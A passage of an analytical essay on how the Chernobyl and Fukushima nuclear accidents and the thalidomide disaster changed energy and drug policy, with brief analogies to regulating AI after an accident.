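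The accident could still have delayed reactors that were already under construction, which would show up in the figures much sooner. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the research, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies and reports a greater slowdown in those with large fossil-fuel reserves. This answers part of the objection, but a delay only postpones a reactor unless the owner abandons it, and delays can't explain why utilities had stopped ordering new reactors before the accident.

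Construction starts are a better measure because they come much closer to the decision to build. Csereklyei recorded how much reactor capacity each of 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009. Starts had already fallen significantly from 1977, but she found that Chernobyl reduced them further, after allowing for a country's energy use and its recent construction. Three Mile Island had no measurable effect worldwide. The journal version, *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014), reaches the same conclusion and adds that Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States.

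Her estimate of Chernobyl's effect shrinks by about a third when she allows for a general downward trend, and her method probably exaggerates what remains. Because nobody knows in advance how long an accident's influence lasts, for each country she tried 30,504 combinations of durations for three accidents and kept the best fit. A search that wide will often find an effect by chance. She acknowledges that some of the results are highly questionable, including one implying that a 1969 accident at Lucens, a small reactor in Switzerland, held back construction in China until 2004.

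The results for individual countries are therefore only suggestive. Csereklyei found no fall in construction starts after Chernobyl in the United States or the United Kingdom, the two countries where Makarin and colleagues looked for the influence of fossil fuels. In the United States, starts were already close to zero, so even if fossil fuel companies did win votes in Congress, they had no new orders to prevent. At most, they could have hindered existing and half-built plants or discouraged a revival.

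In other countries the effect varied in length. It ended in China in 1995 and in India in 1999, but lasted until at least 2009 in Belgium, Canada and Germany. It appears to have lasted as long in France, but France might have stopped building anyway, because by the mid-1980s nuclear plants already produced 65–70% of its electricity and occasionally had to reduce their output to avoid a surplus. Russia started no new plant for twenty years, but energy use across the former Soviet bloc also fell steeply after about 1990. The length of the effect had no clear relation to the distance between a country's capital and Chernobyl, so exposure to fallout does not seem to have determined it.

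Chernobyl's effect on nuclear power was clearest in Italy, where a 1987 referendum led to the closure of all four of the country's nuclear plants. Worldwide, nuclear capacity kept rising, but more slowly, according to GZERO Media (2026). Chernobyl probably caused some of that slowdown, though less than the break in the trend in 1986 suggests. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident just one of the factors that make the technology hard to sell.

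### Older reactors and dirtier air

Demand for electricity kept growing after countries stopped building reactors, and owners ran existing ones past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues estimate that after 1986 the average reactor in a democracy became 3.75 years older, relative to reactors in other countries. Engineers expect about 1,000 core-damaging accidents in every 100 million years of operation with the older generation of reactors, and between 3 and 60 with the newer one. So public fear of nuclear accidents may have helped keep the more dangerous reactors in service. A halt to new AI models could have a similar result if the newer models were safer and people kept using the old ones.

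The estimate of added risk depends only on a reactor's age and generation, so it leaves out repairs and better training. After Chernobyl, for example, engineers gave the remaining RBMK reactors faster shutdown systems. Countries outside the group of 1985 democracies also kept old plants running. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* reports that Ukraine was upgrading its Soviet-era reactors to extend their lives, and that 12 of the 15 were due to reach the end of their 30-year design lifetimes by 2020. If utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s for economic reasons, the existing ones would have aged even without an accident.

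Using satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020, Makarin and colleagues found that airborne particles in nearby cities fell by more than 15% after a nuclear plant opened. They estimated that the cleaner air saved about 816,000 life-years per plant. They then multiplied their lowest estimate for all countries combined, 0.301 fewer reactors per country per year, by 34 countries and 38 years. This gives 389 missing reactors and about 318 million lost life-years. The 2025 version of the paper raises the loss to 380 million.

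They warn readers not to take the figure literally, with good reason. The estimate of 816,000 life-years saved is per plant, but the 389 are reactors, and many plants have more than one. If the average plant had two, the total would fall by half. The pollution data begin fifteen years after the accident. The calculation also assumes that all 34 countries, including those that already had too much capacity, would have kept building at the old pace for 38 years. According to Marginal Revolution, the index that links pollution to lifespan is on the high side. The figure could also be too low, since another of the estimates of lost growth is more than twice as large.

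But the true loss could be a tiny fraction of 318 million life-years and still exceed the harm from radiation. If the disputed estimate of 9,000 later cancer deaths is right, and each person lost thirty years of life, the total is 270,000 life-years. Even if each nuclear plant saves only a tenth of what Makarin and colleagues estimate, four missing plants would account for a greater loss. Marginal Revolution concludes that Chernobyl caused many more deaths through air pollution than through its direct effects. That is probably correct if the accident prevented at least a few plants and fossil fuels replaced them.

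### Two treaties in five months

Chernobyl's link to the treaties is much clearer than its link to the reactors that were never built. Before the accident, international law did not oblige a state to warn its neighbours about a radioactive release. Within five months of the explosion, governments had agreed two binding conventions through the UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The convention on early notification requires a state to report a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. The convention on assistance commits states to help one another in a radiological emergency. The Soviet Union had failed to warn its neighbours about Chernobyl, and the duty to notify addresses that failure so directly that no other explanation for its timing is plausible.

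The Option Space argues that governments could not have acted so quickly without the IAEA. The Soviet Union might have refused to attend a conference convened by Western states, and Western states might have refused to attend one convened by the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, and both sides trusted its experts. The agency also employed people who understood reactors and people who could draft treaties. The UN General Assembly lacked the technical knowledge, a veto could have blocked the Security Council, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development did not include the Soviet Union.

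Other treaties took much longer. Governments spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, although it covered far more issues. The treaty banning landmines is a fairer comparison because its supporters chose a fast procedure, and it still took 14 months.

The IAEA can't fully explain the treaties that followed Chernobyl, because it also existed in 1979. After Three Mile Island it reassessed its voluntary safety standards, and in 1982 it began sending experts to inspect plants at the request of their governments, but no treaty followed. Unlike Three Mile Island, Chernobyl did harm across borders, and it happened as the Soviet leadership was starting to promise more openness under its policy of glasnost. Two accidents are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. AI probably has no comparable agency.

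The conventions also required very little of the governments that signed them. They cover what a state does after an accident, but do not limit the number of reactors or set safety standards for them. Governments had to give up some secrecy but could keep their nuclear programmes. The conventions did not redirect nuclear power, because they did not change how fast it developed, who owned it or what it was used for.

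Reactor operators responded in 1989 by founding a voluntary body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in the United States. Its members likewise inspect one another's plants, and they also compare performance data and hold conferences.

Operators had missed warnings before both accidents, according to Csereklyei. Eighteen months before a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the same failure occurred at Davis-Besse, another American plant. Engineers asked for all similar plants to be warned, but the request got lost in the administration. In 1975, a reactor at Leningrad reportedly had an accident similar to Chernobyl's, and the Soviet authorities never passed on the details. Regular inspections and shared data make operators more likely to hear about such failures before they happen at their own plants.

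## Fukushima and the countries that chose differently

Governments' responses to the Fukushima accident of March 2011 can be compared in a way that their responses to earlier nuclear accidents can't, because every government saw the same event within the same few days. Germany closed eight reactors and passed a law to close the rest. Japan shut down all its reactors and slowly restarted some of them. China stopped approving new reactors for nineteen months and then resumed building.

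| Country | Reactors in March 2011 | First response | Reactors in operation since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17 | Took the oldest off the grid within days | None since April 2023 |
| Japan | 54, of which 37 were running | Shut down all of them by May 2012 | 15 in April 2026 |
| China | 13 | Suspended approvals and reviewed safety | 59 at the end of 2025 |

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the flooding led to a meltdown. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) reports an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015 and none directly attributable to radiation. According to *After Fukushima*, by Germany's federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE), this was the first accident of such severity in a Western-designed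 light-water reactor. Governments therefore could not dismiss it as a product of Soviet engineering, as they could Chernobyl.

### Germany

Germans had been fighting over nuclear power since the 1970s. In 1975, 28,000 protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, in Baden-Württemberg, and stopped its construction. About 200,000 people demonstrated after Three Mile Island, and the movement was a driving force behind the founding of the Green Party in 1980, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021).

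Germany's Greens and Social Democrats won the 1998 federal election, and two years later their government agreed with the big utilities to phase out nuclear power. The agreement, which became law in 2002, banned new plants and limited how much electricity each existing plant could generate before it had to close. The limits were equivalent to an average life of 32 years, so the last plant would have closed in about 2022.

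Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) had objected to the exit from the start. They won the 2009 election, and in December 2010 their coalition extended the lives of seven plants by eight years and the other ten by fourteen. Some 40,000 people had already protested against the plan in Berlin that autumn. The extension was three months old when the tsunami struck, and its opponents were well organised. The next day, 60,000 people formed a human chain from Stuttgart to a nuclear plant about 45 kilometres away (Neumann 2011, *How the Greens took Baden-Württemberg*). The organisers must have planned it before the accident, because a protest that size takes more than a day to arrange.

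Merkel's government suspended the extension on March 14 and 15 and ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid for three months. An eighth was already offline. Twelve days later, Baden-Württemberg, which the CDU had governed since 1953, held a state election. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24.2%, according to World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state*, and together with the Social Democrats they finished three points ahead of the CDU and its partner. A Green politician became premier of a German state for the first time. In Spiegel Online's view, voters had seen the sudden closures as electioneering. The margin was small enough that the accident could have decided the result, although the CDU might have lost some of those votes anyway over the extension.

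The threat to politicians in office may matter more than changes in their beliefs about reactors. Csereklyei summarises research by Daniel Nohrstedt on Sweden, which held a referendum after Three Mile Island and decided to abandon nuclear power by 2010. Nohrstedt concluded that short-term political interests and concern for image drove the decision. After Chernobyl, a far worse accident, the Swedish government did not speed up the phase-out despite immense public pressure.

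New information about German reactors doesn't explain the decision either. Safety reviews after the accident found the plants highly robust, though emergency planning could be somewhat better. A government-appointed ethics commission concluded that the country could stop using nuclear power within a decade, and more than 80% of the federal parliament voted for the exit. The Left Party voted against it partly because it wanted a faster exit. The law of August 2011 cancelled the extension, closed the eight idle reactors for good and required the other nine to close by the end of 2022.

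The accident's effect in Germany therefore depends on which earlier law is used for comparison. It brought some closures forward by as much as fourteen years compared with the law in force the day before, but the final date hardly moved from what it would have been under the 2002 law, and the main change was that eight reactors closed early. A later government of Greens and Social Democrats might have repealed the extension without any accident. Fukushima probably caused the closures of 2011 and ended the extension sooner than an election would have, but Germany had already adopted the policy of leaving nuclear power in 2002.

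An energy crisis then delayed the exit by three and a half months but did not stop it. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the finance minister wanted to run the last three plants well into 2024, while the Green economy minister reluctantly accepted keeping two of them on standby until mid-April 2023. Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by ordering all three to run until April 15, 2023, according to DW's *Germany and nuclear power*.

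In June 2026 a group of former plant managers asked the German government to restart reactors. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that they rely on a study, co-written by a pro-nuclear campaign group, which found that owners could modernise up to 14 reactors. The managers concede that, under current rules, the plants' owners have no interest in restarting them.

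### Japan

Japan's nuclear shutdown took fourteen months. Reactors stopped for mandatory inspections and did not restart, and by May 2012 none was running. Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and stricter safety standards that every reactor had to meet before restarting. The first lasting restart was in August 2015, on the southern island of Kyushu.

The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on the northwest coast, shows what the standards involve. It was the world's largest nuclear plant before it closed, and its owner, TEPCO, also operated the wrecked plant at Fukushima. Power Magazine's *Reactor Restart Rekindling Japan's Nuclear Renaissance* (2026) lists a seawall about 15 metres high and a kilometre long, watertight doors, generators on trucks, a filter for radioactive gas, and a reservoir that can cool a reactor for at least a week. Such work is expensive, and an owner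 may reasonably decide that an old reactor isn't worth the expense. The US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026) counts only 32 reactors as still operable. Of these, 15 are running, three have initial approval, six are under review and eight have no application.

By custom, a Japanese utility seeks the agreement of the host town and the prefecture, as well as the regulator's approval, before it restarts a reactor. This gives local politicians something close to a veto. It was a particular obstacle for TEPCO, which had to persuade Niigata Prefecture to trust the company responsible for Fukushima. TEPCO began starting Unit 6 on January 21, 2026, but stopped within hours because of an alarm. It tried again on February 9, and after a minor electrical fault the reactor entered commercial operation on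 April 16, according to Nuclear News' *Japan's TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026). It was the fifteenth reactor to return to service, and the first of TEPCO's to do so. The fifteen have a combined capacity of 14.6 gigawatts, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, and six of them are more than forty years old.

The cost of imported fuel is the main pressure to restart reactors. Nuclear plants had supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity, and utilities replaced them mostly by burning more coal, oil and gas in power stations that had often stood idle. Fossil fuels' share of electricity generation rose from 62% to 88% in four years. The economy ministry estimated that the replacement cost 3.1 trillion yen a year between 2011 and 2014, or 0.65% of national income. Japan must import all its natural gas, so officials can present each restart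 as a saving. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's Unit 6 alone could replace about 1.3 million tons of liquefied gas a year.

Japan's government wants nuclear power to supply about 20% of electricity by the 2040 fiscal year, up from 9% in 2024, which would take up to 30 reactors. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that Japan restarted Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa during a global oil crisis, but that the spent-fuel pools there and at two other plants will be full within five years. By September, delays at several reactors and a data scandal had slowed the programme again, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken*.

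### China

China's cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals for new nuclear plants on March 16, 2011, and ordered safety checks of the plants in operation or under construction. But existing reactors kept running, and builders carried on with the 25 units already under way, according to World Nuclear News' *Three Chinese reactor projects underway*. The council held back only four approved reactors due to start construction that year, though an experimental one was also delayed.

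Inspectors finished their reviews in October 2011 and found no major breaches of the safety rules. According to the Belfer Center's *China's nuclear energy industry one year after Fukushima*, the State Council still sent the resulting safety plan back for changes in February 2012, which suggests that the review was more than a formality. On October 24, 2012, Premier Wen Jiabao announced a steady return to normal construction.

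The stricter new terms required all new plants to meet the safety standards of the latest generation of reactors and barred inland construction before the end of 2015, according to NRDC's *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*. Before the accident, some officials had spoken of as many as 40 new projects between 2011 and 2015, and at least seven inland provinces had applied for one. Lan (2012), in *China to resume construction of nuclear plants*, reported that the government would now start only a few by 2015. Fukushima therefore slowed China's programme for several years, although the suspension itself was short.

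The slowdown is hard to see in today's totals. Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026) reports that China had 59 commercial reactors with a capacity of 62.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026) reports that the State Council approved eight more on July 31, 2026. The total might have been higher without the pause, but officials' announced plans are a poor guide to what a country would have built.

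### The cost of closing working reactors

Closing a working reactor wastes more than cancelling a planned one, because the owner has already paid for construction and the power it could still generate is cheap. The closures after Fukushima were sudden, so economists could compare conditions before and after.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) puts the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year. Most of this comes from deaths caused by air pollution, because fossil-fuel plants ran more than they would have if the reactors had stayed open. The study combines estimates of how much more each plant generated because of the closures with the number of people living nearby and medical estimates of the harm from pollution. An earlier version put the cost at roughly $12 billion a year, with 1,100 extra deaths, which Marginal Revolution's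 *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) cited as proof that the exit had killed thousands.

The estimate depends heavily on the value placed on a life. The earlier version used $7.9 million, which puts the cost of 1,100 deaths at $8.7 billion. Halving that value would cut the total cost by more than a third. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* points out that the figure covers only German residents, although pollution crosses borders, and that closing the plants also had benefits, chiefly a lower risk of accidents and less waste. Jarvis and colleagues reply that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly for the benefits to exceed the costs. They are probably right about the decision to close the plants, but their estimate covers the whole exit, and not all of that cost is due to Fukushima, because the 2002 law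 would have closed the same reactors eventually.

Neidell and colleagues studied a less obvious harm in Japan, where higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less. Prices were regulated and had been similar across the country before the accident, but afterwards they rose most where utilities had relied heavily on nuclear power. Between January 2011 and December 2014, the price rose by 38% in the Tokyo region and 33% in Hokkaido, but by only 15% in Chugoku, where nuclear plants had supplied 3% of the power.

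Using monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014, they found that a 10% rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3%. They also estimated that each hour below freezing raised the death rate slightly compared with an hour at 15–19°C, and raised it more when electricity was expensive. Combining these results, they attributed about 320 deaths a year to the higher prices, or 1,280 between 2011 and 2014. The cities held 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths.

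Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher prices killed more people than the accident did. The 1,280 deaths they attribute to higher prices in the cities they studied far exceed the projected 130 deaths from radiation. But including the 1,232 evacuation deaths raises the accident's total to 1,362, slightly more than 1,280. Their conclusion then depends on the national figure, which is based on the assumption that people elsewhere had similar weather and responded to prices in the same way.

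The shutdown may not explain the whole price rise. The price rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, and unrest in the Middle East made oil expensive in those years. If a similar part of the rise in Tokyo had other causes, more than a third of the deaths there would have little to do with closing reactors. But the study leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, so the full toll of the shutdown could still be higher than the estimate.

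### Why the responses differed

Distance from the accident was a poor guide to how a country responded. Csereklyei, writing in early 2013, thought that Fukushima might have a larger and longer effect on nearby countries, but also that accidents have lasting effects where governments face severe public pressure. China is much closer to Fukushima than Germany, yet it resumed building while Germany was closing plants. Public pressure fits the German case far better than distance does. The contrast with China also fits the evidence that democracies slowed down more after Chernobyl, although that can't explain why the outcomes in Germany and Japan, both democracies, differed so much.

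Germany's opponents of nuclear power had a strong party, an election two weeks away and an exit law that parliament only had to restore. In Kingdon's terms, the solution was ready before the problem reached the top of the agenda. Japan's central government decided in 2014 to bring reactors back, but the regulator and the prefectures could each delay restarts, so the country neither gave up nuclear power nor recovered it quickly. China's State Council could stop and resume reactor approvals without asking voters.

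The available alternatives also mattered, particularly in Japan, where the cost of imported fuel gave the government a reason to keep nuclear power despite its unpopularity. A government that badly needs AI might behave similarly after an AI accident. But the German case suggests a limit to this explanation. Germany had an obvious reason to keep its last reactors when gas became scarce in 2022, yet it ran them for only three and a half months longer than planned.

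China lifted its suspension within two years. In Japan, fewer than a third of the original reactors are running after fifteen years. Germany has kept to its exit through two changes of chancellor, and demolition is making the exit steadily harder to reverse. The former plant managers want the government to halt the dismantling, among other changes.

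## Thalidomide and the power to approve drugs

In October 1962, the thalidomide disaster led the United States to give its drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the power to keep a medicine off the market until its maker had proved that it worked. Nearly all of the harm from thalidomide had occurred in other countries. The disaster explains the law's timing much better than its contents, because a senator had already been trying to pass a drug bill for other reasons. The new rules seem to have roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug in their first decade, and small firms suffered most.

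### How doctors found the cause

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 for insomnia and morning sickness, and the Distillers Company sold it in Britain as Distaval, according to The Independent. Rats survived any dose, so the drug seemed unusually safe, but nobody had studied its use in pregnancy. Germans could buy it without a prescription, and ACSH, an American science advocacy group, reports that 14 companies sold it in 46 countries.

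The first reports of babies with an unusual pattern of severe limb deformities appeared in Germany in 1960, according to Global Health NOW, and doctors recognised in 1961 that the mothers had taken thalidomide. *The Woman Who Said No 50 Times* (2026) credits Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia with discovering the link independently.

Thalidomide's harm was easier to trace to the drug than most side effects are. In the typical deformity, called phocomelia, a baby's hands or feet grow almost directly from the shoulders or hips. It is so rare that a cluster of cases stood out, and doctors could ask the mothers what they had taken. If the drug had slightly raised the rate of a common illness, such as heart disease, the harm would have been much harder to detect. Even so, about a year passed between the first reports and the discovery of the cause, while pregnant women went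 on taking the drug.

### Frances Kelsey's delay

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as Kevadon in 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the FDA. Under the law at the time, a new drug went on sale automatically unless the agency rejected it within 60 days. Kelsey repeatedly declared the application incomplete as Merrell sent more material, and each time this restarted the clock, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains. She worked with a team of reviewers who were applying new professional standards, according to Warsh's *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science* (2018).

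According to Smithsonian Magazine, the reviewers objected mainly that Merrell relied on testimonials from doctors instead of proper studies. In early 1961, Kelsey read a report in the *British Medical Journal* that long-term users were developing painful and possibly permanent nerve damage. European pharmacies were already restricting the drug for this reason, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), but the news took months to reach the FDA. In May she wrote to Merrell, accusing it of knowing about the British evidence and failing to disclose it. Joseph Murray, Merrell's representative, telephoned her superior and called the letter "somewhat libelous", but her superior supported her. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that the nerve damage also led her to ask for proof that the drug did not harm the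 fetus. Merrell thought a warning label would be enough. Warsh reports that the company had five tons of the drug waiting in American warehouses.

Merrell withdrew its application on March 8, 1962, after thalidomide had already left the German and British markets. Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market long enough for doctors in other countries to discover the danger to the fetus. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, which argues that the 1962 law did more harm than the drug, gives her less credit. It repeats a former colleague's story that she delayed because she had mislaid some of Merrell's papers. The story is hard to reconcile with her letters, which object to the evidence.

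Kelsey could not stop Merrell from distributing the drug for testing. Companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors with almost no supervision, and the doctors did not have to tell patients that the drugs were experimental. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, including 624 reported as pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy. Other counts of American victims run as high as 17.

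### A stalled bill and a leaked story

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had been investigating the drug industry because of its high profits. He wanted to shorten patents drastically, restrict marketing, lower prices and make companies prove that their drugs worked. His bill was making little progress, and President John F. Kennedy opposed it.

In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published a front-page story by Morton Mintz about Frances Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept thalidomide off the market. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter writes in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, that Senator Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the details to Mintz to help Kefauver's drug bill. A former FDA employee reviews the book in Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and within weeks he went from opposing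 the bill to calling it too weak. Both houses of Congress passed it unanimously in October.

Carpenter concludes that the FDA and its allies in Congress did more than the catastrophe to bring about the law. He sees the same pattern in 1938, when Congress first required companies to show that drugs were safe. A poisonous medicine called elixir of sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people the year before, but the FDA had already been asking for more power. Newspapers paid little attention to the deaths, mostly of Black men, until an official report highlighted the death of a young white girl.

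Carpenter is right that someone had to turn the thalidomide story into a reason to pass the bill. But Kefauver had a bill and allies before July 1962 and was still losing. Without thalidomide, Congress would probably have passed a weaker law or a later one. In Kingdon's terms, Kefauver was a policy entrepreneur who already had a solution, and the disaster gave him the problem and the public mood.

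A mostly foreign disaster changed American law partly because Americans learned at the same time that thalidomide had harmed thousands of children abroad, that one official's persistence had protected their own, and that doctors in the United States had been giving patients the drug despite her efforts. President Kennedy warned the public to check their medicine cabinets.

Congress dropped most of what Kefauver had originally wanted. The final law did not shorten patents or control prices, and its only remaining patent provision concerned information. The FDA drafted new provisions to prevent another thalidomide, and the rules on testing drugs in people fit that purpose best. The requirement to prove that drugs work came from Kefauver's earlier plans.

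The Cato Institute objects that thalidomide was unsafe, not ineffective, and that the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs. This objection applies to the requirement to prove effectiveness, which had little to do with the disaster, but not to the rules on testing, because the drug reached American women through careless testing. The Cato Institute also quotes two drug researchers who believe even the new rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect. That may be true, but the rules would at least have brought the distribution of those 2.5 million tablets under supervision.

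### What the law changed

Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962*, usually called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, revised the 1938 law at almost every stage of a drug's life.

| Stage | Under the 1938 law | After 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on people | Almost no government supervision | The FDA could require the results of animal tests first, and records of the trial |
| Consent | Doctors need not say that a drug was experimental | Doctors had to inform patients and obtain consent, with exceptions |
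| Evidence for approval | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| If the FDA did nothing | The drug went on sale after 60 days | The drug stayed off the market |
| After approval | Little further control | Companies kept records and reported problems, and the government could withdraw approval |

The law required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, which it defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. A controlled study compares patients who receive a drug with similar patients who don't. Many people recover without treatment, so without this comparison a doctor may honestly credit a useless drug for a recovery. Testimonials like those in Merrell's application would no longer be enough. The FDA also applied the standard to older products, and throughout the 1960s contractors tested drugs that it had approved between 1938 and 1962, according to Neal Museum's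 *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024).

Before 1962, a drug was approved automatically if the reviewer ran out of time. Afterwards, delay hurt the company, because it could not sell the drug while it waited. The government had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. Doctors could ignore the consent rule when they thought that asking was not feasible or was against the patient's interests.

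Seidman illustrates the burden with applications from the drug company Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. The comparison is rough because the drugs were very different. The law also dates from October 1962, so it is unlikely to explain most of the increase between 1958 and 1962. Companies and the FDA were probably already demanding more evidence.

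Britain and West Germany, where thalidomide had been on sale, had more victims than the United States but took longer to adopt equally strict rules. Until 1963, a company in Britain only had to register a new drug with the Ministry of Health. A new Committee on Safety of Drugs then began to review safety before sale, as the FDA had done since 1938, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The European Economic Community told its members in 1965 to require authorisation before sale, but West Germany did not pass a law requiring proof of effectiveness until 1976.

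### Fewer new drugs

American companies introduced far fewer drugs after 1962. The table is based on figures from Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. It counts new chemical entities, meaning compounds that no company had sold in the country before, and leaves out new combinations and doses of existing drugs.

| Period | New chemical entities | Average yearly sales of each in its first three years | Share of all prescription drug sales |
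|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | $1.7 million | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | $2.7 million | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | $3.2 million | 5.5% |

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the demand for medicine, measured by such things as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He predicted how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 if that relationship had continued. The actual number was 61% lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

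The loss would have mattered less if the missing drugs had been useless, so Peltzman looked at what doctors bought. If companies had been fooling doctors with false claims, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned the truth, but it changed little over the first four years, even before 1962. Evaluations by hospitals and other experts also suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by avoiding ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer drugs and less information about them, and about $50 million from weaker competition.

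FDA officials replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. Peltzman's figures give this little support. Companies introduced an average of 44 new chemical entities a year between 1959 and 1962, more than in the preceding years, and 17 a year over the next four years. However, the 1959–1962 average could hide a fall late in that period. The officials also argued that the number of important drugs had stayed steady, but Grabowski and colleagues found that most academic lists of such drugs show a decline.

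At a Senate hearing in 1973, Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman had mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but he was an economist and declined to vouch for any particular drug. He added that his case depended just as much on drugs that nobody had developed. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use, so a drug's absence from the market isn't always a loss.

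A more serious problem is that Peltzman's method counts every change after 1962 as an effect of the law. Companies may have already made the easier discoveries, and better but expensive safety tests had become available. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies, who might have become more careful regardless of the law. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the entire FDA staff had "gone fishing for the next couple of years".

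Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies had the same science and had lived through the same disaster but faced much lighter rules until 1971. For each country, they counted the new drugs discovered and introduced there, relative to what companies had spent on research about five years earlier.

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell almost threefold in Britain and almost sixfold in the United States. If the causes common to both countries had the same effect in each, they explain a threefold fall in the United States, and the American rules explain the remaining twofold fall. More detailed calculations gave a similar result, with the rules raising the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This accounts for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

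This is better evidence than Peltzman's, though Britain is an imperfect comparison. Its rules became stricter in 1963, and British companies developed many drugs with the American market in mind. Both would have reduced British productivity and made the American law look less harmful than it was. But the British data include only two years before 1962, and some of the difference may come from changes in the American industry unrelated to the FDA. Britain's later experience supports the main finding. British productivity fell by more than half between 1966–70 and 1970–74, when Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

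How the FDA applied the law also mattered. It approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one suspicious official could block them. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. FDA officials took his work more seriously than Peltzman's because he discussed particular drugs, and the agency began to remove bottlenecks. By 1974 Wardell thought the agency had improved markedly.

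Much of the delay has since disappeared. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviewers. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before that change to 10.0 months since 2012, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time*. Asterisk's reviewer writes that the agency is now the fastest in the world. It has approved just under 56 new drugs and biological products a year over the past decade, according to American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development*. The standard of proof has also become more flexible. *The majority of novel drugs approved by FDA rely on evidence* (Conti, 2025) found that 66% of the new compounds approved in 2024 relied on a single trial.

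Development costs, however, have kept rising. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts them at more than $3.5 billion per new drug, after five decades of declining efficiency. A law passed in 1962 is unlikely to be the main reason for a decline that has lasted so long. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, revisits the question using newer events and estimates that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. This is good evidence that delay can do great harm in an emergency, but it is of little use for judging how many drugs the 1962 law prevented.

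### Small firms and large ones

The doubling of costs was an average, and the effect of the rules differed greatly between companies. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again used British trends to isolate the effect of the American rules, but grouped companies by research spending. Small American firms suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest firms suffered only moderate reductions and apparently benefited overall, because weaker competition increased their sales by more than the rules cost them.

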